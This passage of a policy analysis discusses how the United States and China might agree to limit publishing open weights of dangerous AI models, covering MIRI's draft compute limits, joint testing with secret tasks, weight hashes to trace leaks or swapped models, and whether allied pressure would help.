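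Earlier talks give some reason for low expectations. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but published no agreement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was useful, but it didn't require either side to give up anything it was doing. Unrelated disputes can also halt talks. In July 2024, Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan.

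The new dialogue could begin with issues that are easier to agree on than a ban. John Quelch, the American president of Duke Kunshan University, told the Global Times that the two countries could cooperate on testing, technical standards and ways to report serious incidents. If someone used a Kimi model to attack hospitals in both countries, for example, investigators could share evidence on how the attack worked. Seeing the same evidence would help officials agree on which capabilities are too dangerous to release.

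### What a joint limit might look like

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that fears human extinction from superintelligent AI, published a much more ambitious draft agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Members would also move large groups of AI chips into facilities that inspectors could check.

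Such a limit would end the development of models like K3, whether open or closed. K3 may have taken about 10^25 FLOP to train, ten times the limit, and even Kimi K2 took about three times the limit. MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt its proposal.

If a non-member country tried to build superintelligence, members of MIRI's proposed agreement could restrict its trade and freeze its assets. As a last resort, they could sabotage its AI projects or use military force against its hardware. MIRI can defend these measures because it believes that one successful project could kill everyone. Threatening them over a model that helps criminals break into small companies would be far out of proportion, and it would achieve nothing once the weights were public.

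Restricting publication alone would require much less of both governments. They could agree on a few tests of hacking and biological skill, and forbid their own companies to publish the weights of models that score too high. Moonshot and Amazon could both keep training stronger models and selling access through an API, so neither government would have to stop its companies from advancing. Beijing would give up some influence, and Washington some commercial freedom. This agreement would do little about superintelligence, which could appear in a closed model first.

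### Checking a promise not to publish

Inspectors would not need to find every secret model, because a release is easy to notice. Testing models before release and establishing where a suspicious file came from would be harder.

Chinese developers are unlikely to send unreleased weights to CAISI, and American developers would not send theirs to Beijing. Testers from each country could instead run an agreed set of tests on their own developers' machines. The other country would add some secret tasks on the day of testing, to prevent a company from training its model for the test. For biology, both governments would have to choose tasks that reveal nothing useful to each other's weapons scientists.

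Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro both with and without hacking material, so a company could submit the safer version for testing and publish the more dangerous one. To detect a swap, the testers could calculate a hash of the weights they examined, which is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the file. When Moonshot published the model, anyone could calculate the hash of the download and check that it matched.

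The testers would keep the hash of any model that failed. If a file with the same hash then appeared on a torrent site, even under a different name, they could identify the developer. Compressing the model or fine-tuning it slightly would change the hash, so the testers should also record samples of the weights and the model's answers to unusual questions. These would be good but not conclusive evidence that a modified copy had the same origin.

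A hash cannot show whether leaked weights were stolen or deliberately released, so the agreement would have to require strong security for any model that failed, with inspections by at least the developer's own government. Beijing is already considering penalties for leaks, so this requirement may be easier to negotiate than most other terms.

A company could also hide its best model from the testers and let an apparently unrelated group publish it later. The lack of an official test would itself be suspicious. Very few organisations can train a model at that level, so investigators could compare the published weights with each organisation's earlier models.

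### Whether allied pressure would help

Beijing has responded to American pressure before. In 2015, after the Obama administration prepared sanctions over Chinese hacking of American companies, Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal business secrets for commercial advantage. The security firm FireEye found a large drop in Chinese intrusions, although the decline had started in 2014. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. A promise not to publish weights would at least be easier to monitor.

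European law may already be influencing DeepSeek. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists four systemic risks that developers should manage: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's policy has almost the same list and uses the term "systemic risk". The policy appeared four months after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. The similarity does not prove that DeepSeek wrote the policy in response to EU law, because it may have had other reasons, including Chinese rules and its new investors. But it suggests that a published rule that applies to everyone can influence a Chinese company without a threat against China.

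Pressure could instead make Beijing less willing to limit releases. Cheung and Wang describe its support for open weights as partly a hedge against American chip controls, so tighter controls make the hedge more valuable. Threats could also make a compromise look like surrender. An expert cited in Ma's article accuses others of using a "security" narrative to push for technological blockades. When Amodei said in December that the US industry should not pause development unless China joined a global pause, a Global Times commentary dismissed the call as self-interest.

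A Chinese company that expects sanctions whatever it does also has little reason to submit its models for testing, so broad pressure on Chinese AI probably makes voluntary restraint less likely, although it may still slow the companies down. A narrower demand has a better chance. Washington could ask Beijing to hold back models that fail a test, apply the same test to Amazon and Meta, and promise that companies that comply will keep their access to American customers. Beijing could present that at home as an agreement between equals. An attack that used an open-weight model against Chinese companies would probably do more to persuade Beijing than either pressure or such an offer, but by then the model would already be public.

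### Who else could publish

If Beijing restrained every Chinese developer, American companies would have the most capable open-weight models. At the start of December, the best would have been Amazon's Ergo, and the open-weight lag on Raschka's general index would have been less than three months longer than it was. Beijing would therefore have good reason to ask for limits on Amazon in return.

Other countries are further from the frontier. France has Mistral, and the UAE has money, American chips and several open models. Russia's Sber published the weights of a model with about 700 billion parameters in late 2025, but it has trouble buying advanced chips. In September 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That comes to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half of what K3 may have needed, yet Apertus is far weaker, so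 computing power alone is evidently not enough to compete with Moonshot.

A new developer could, however, start from a published model, as Anysphere did when it built Composer 2 on a Kimi model. Another company could continue training K3.1 Pro on its own chips, add the material about cyberattacks that Moonshot left out, and publish the result from a country that had not joined any agreement.
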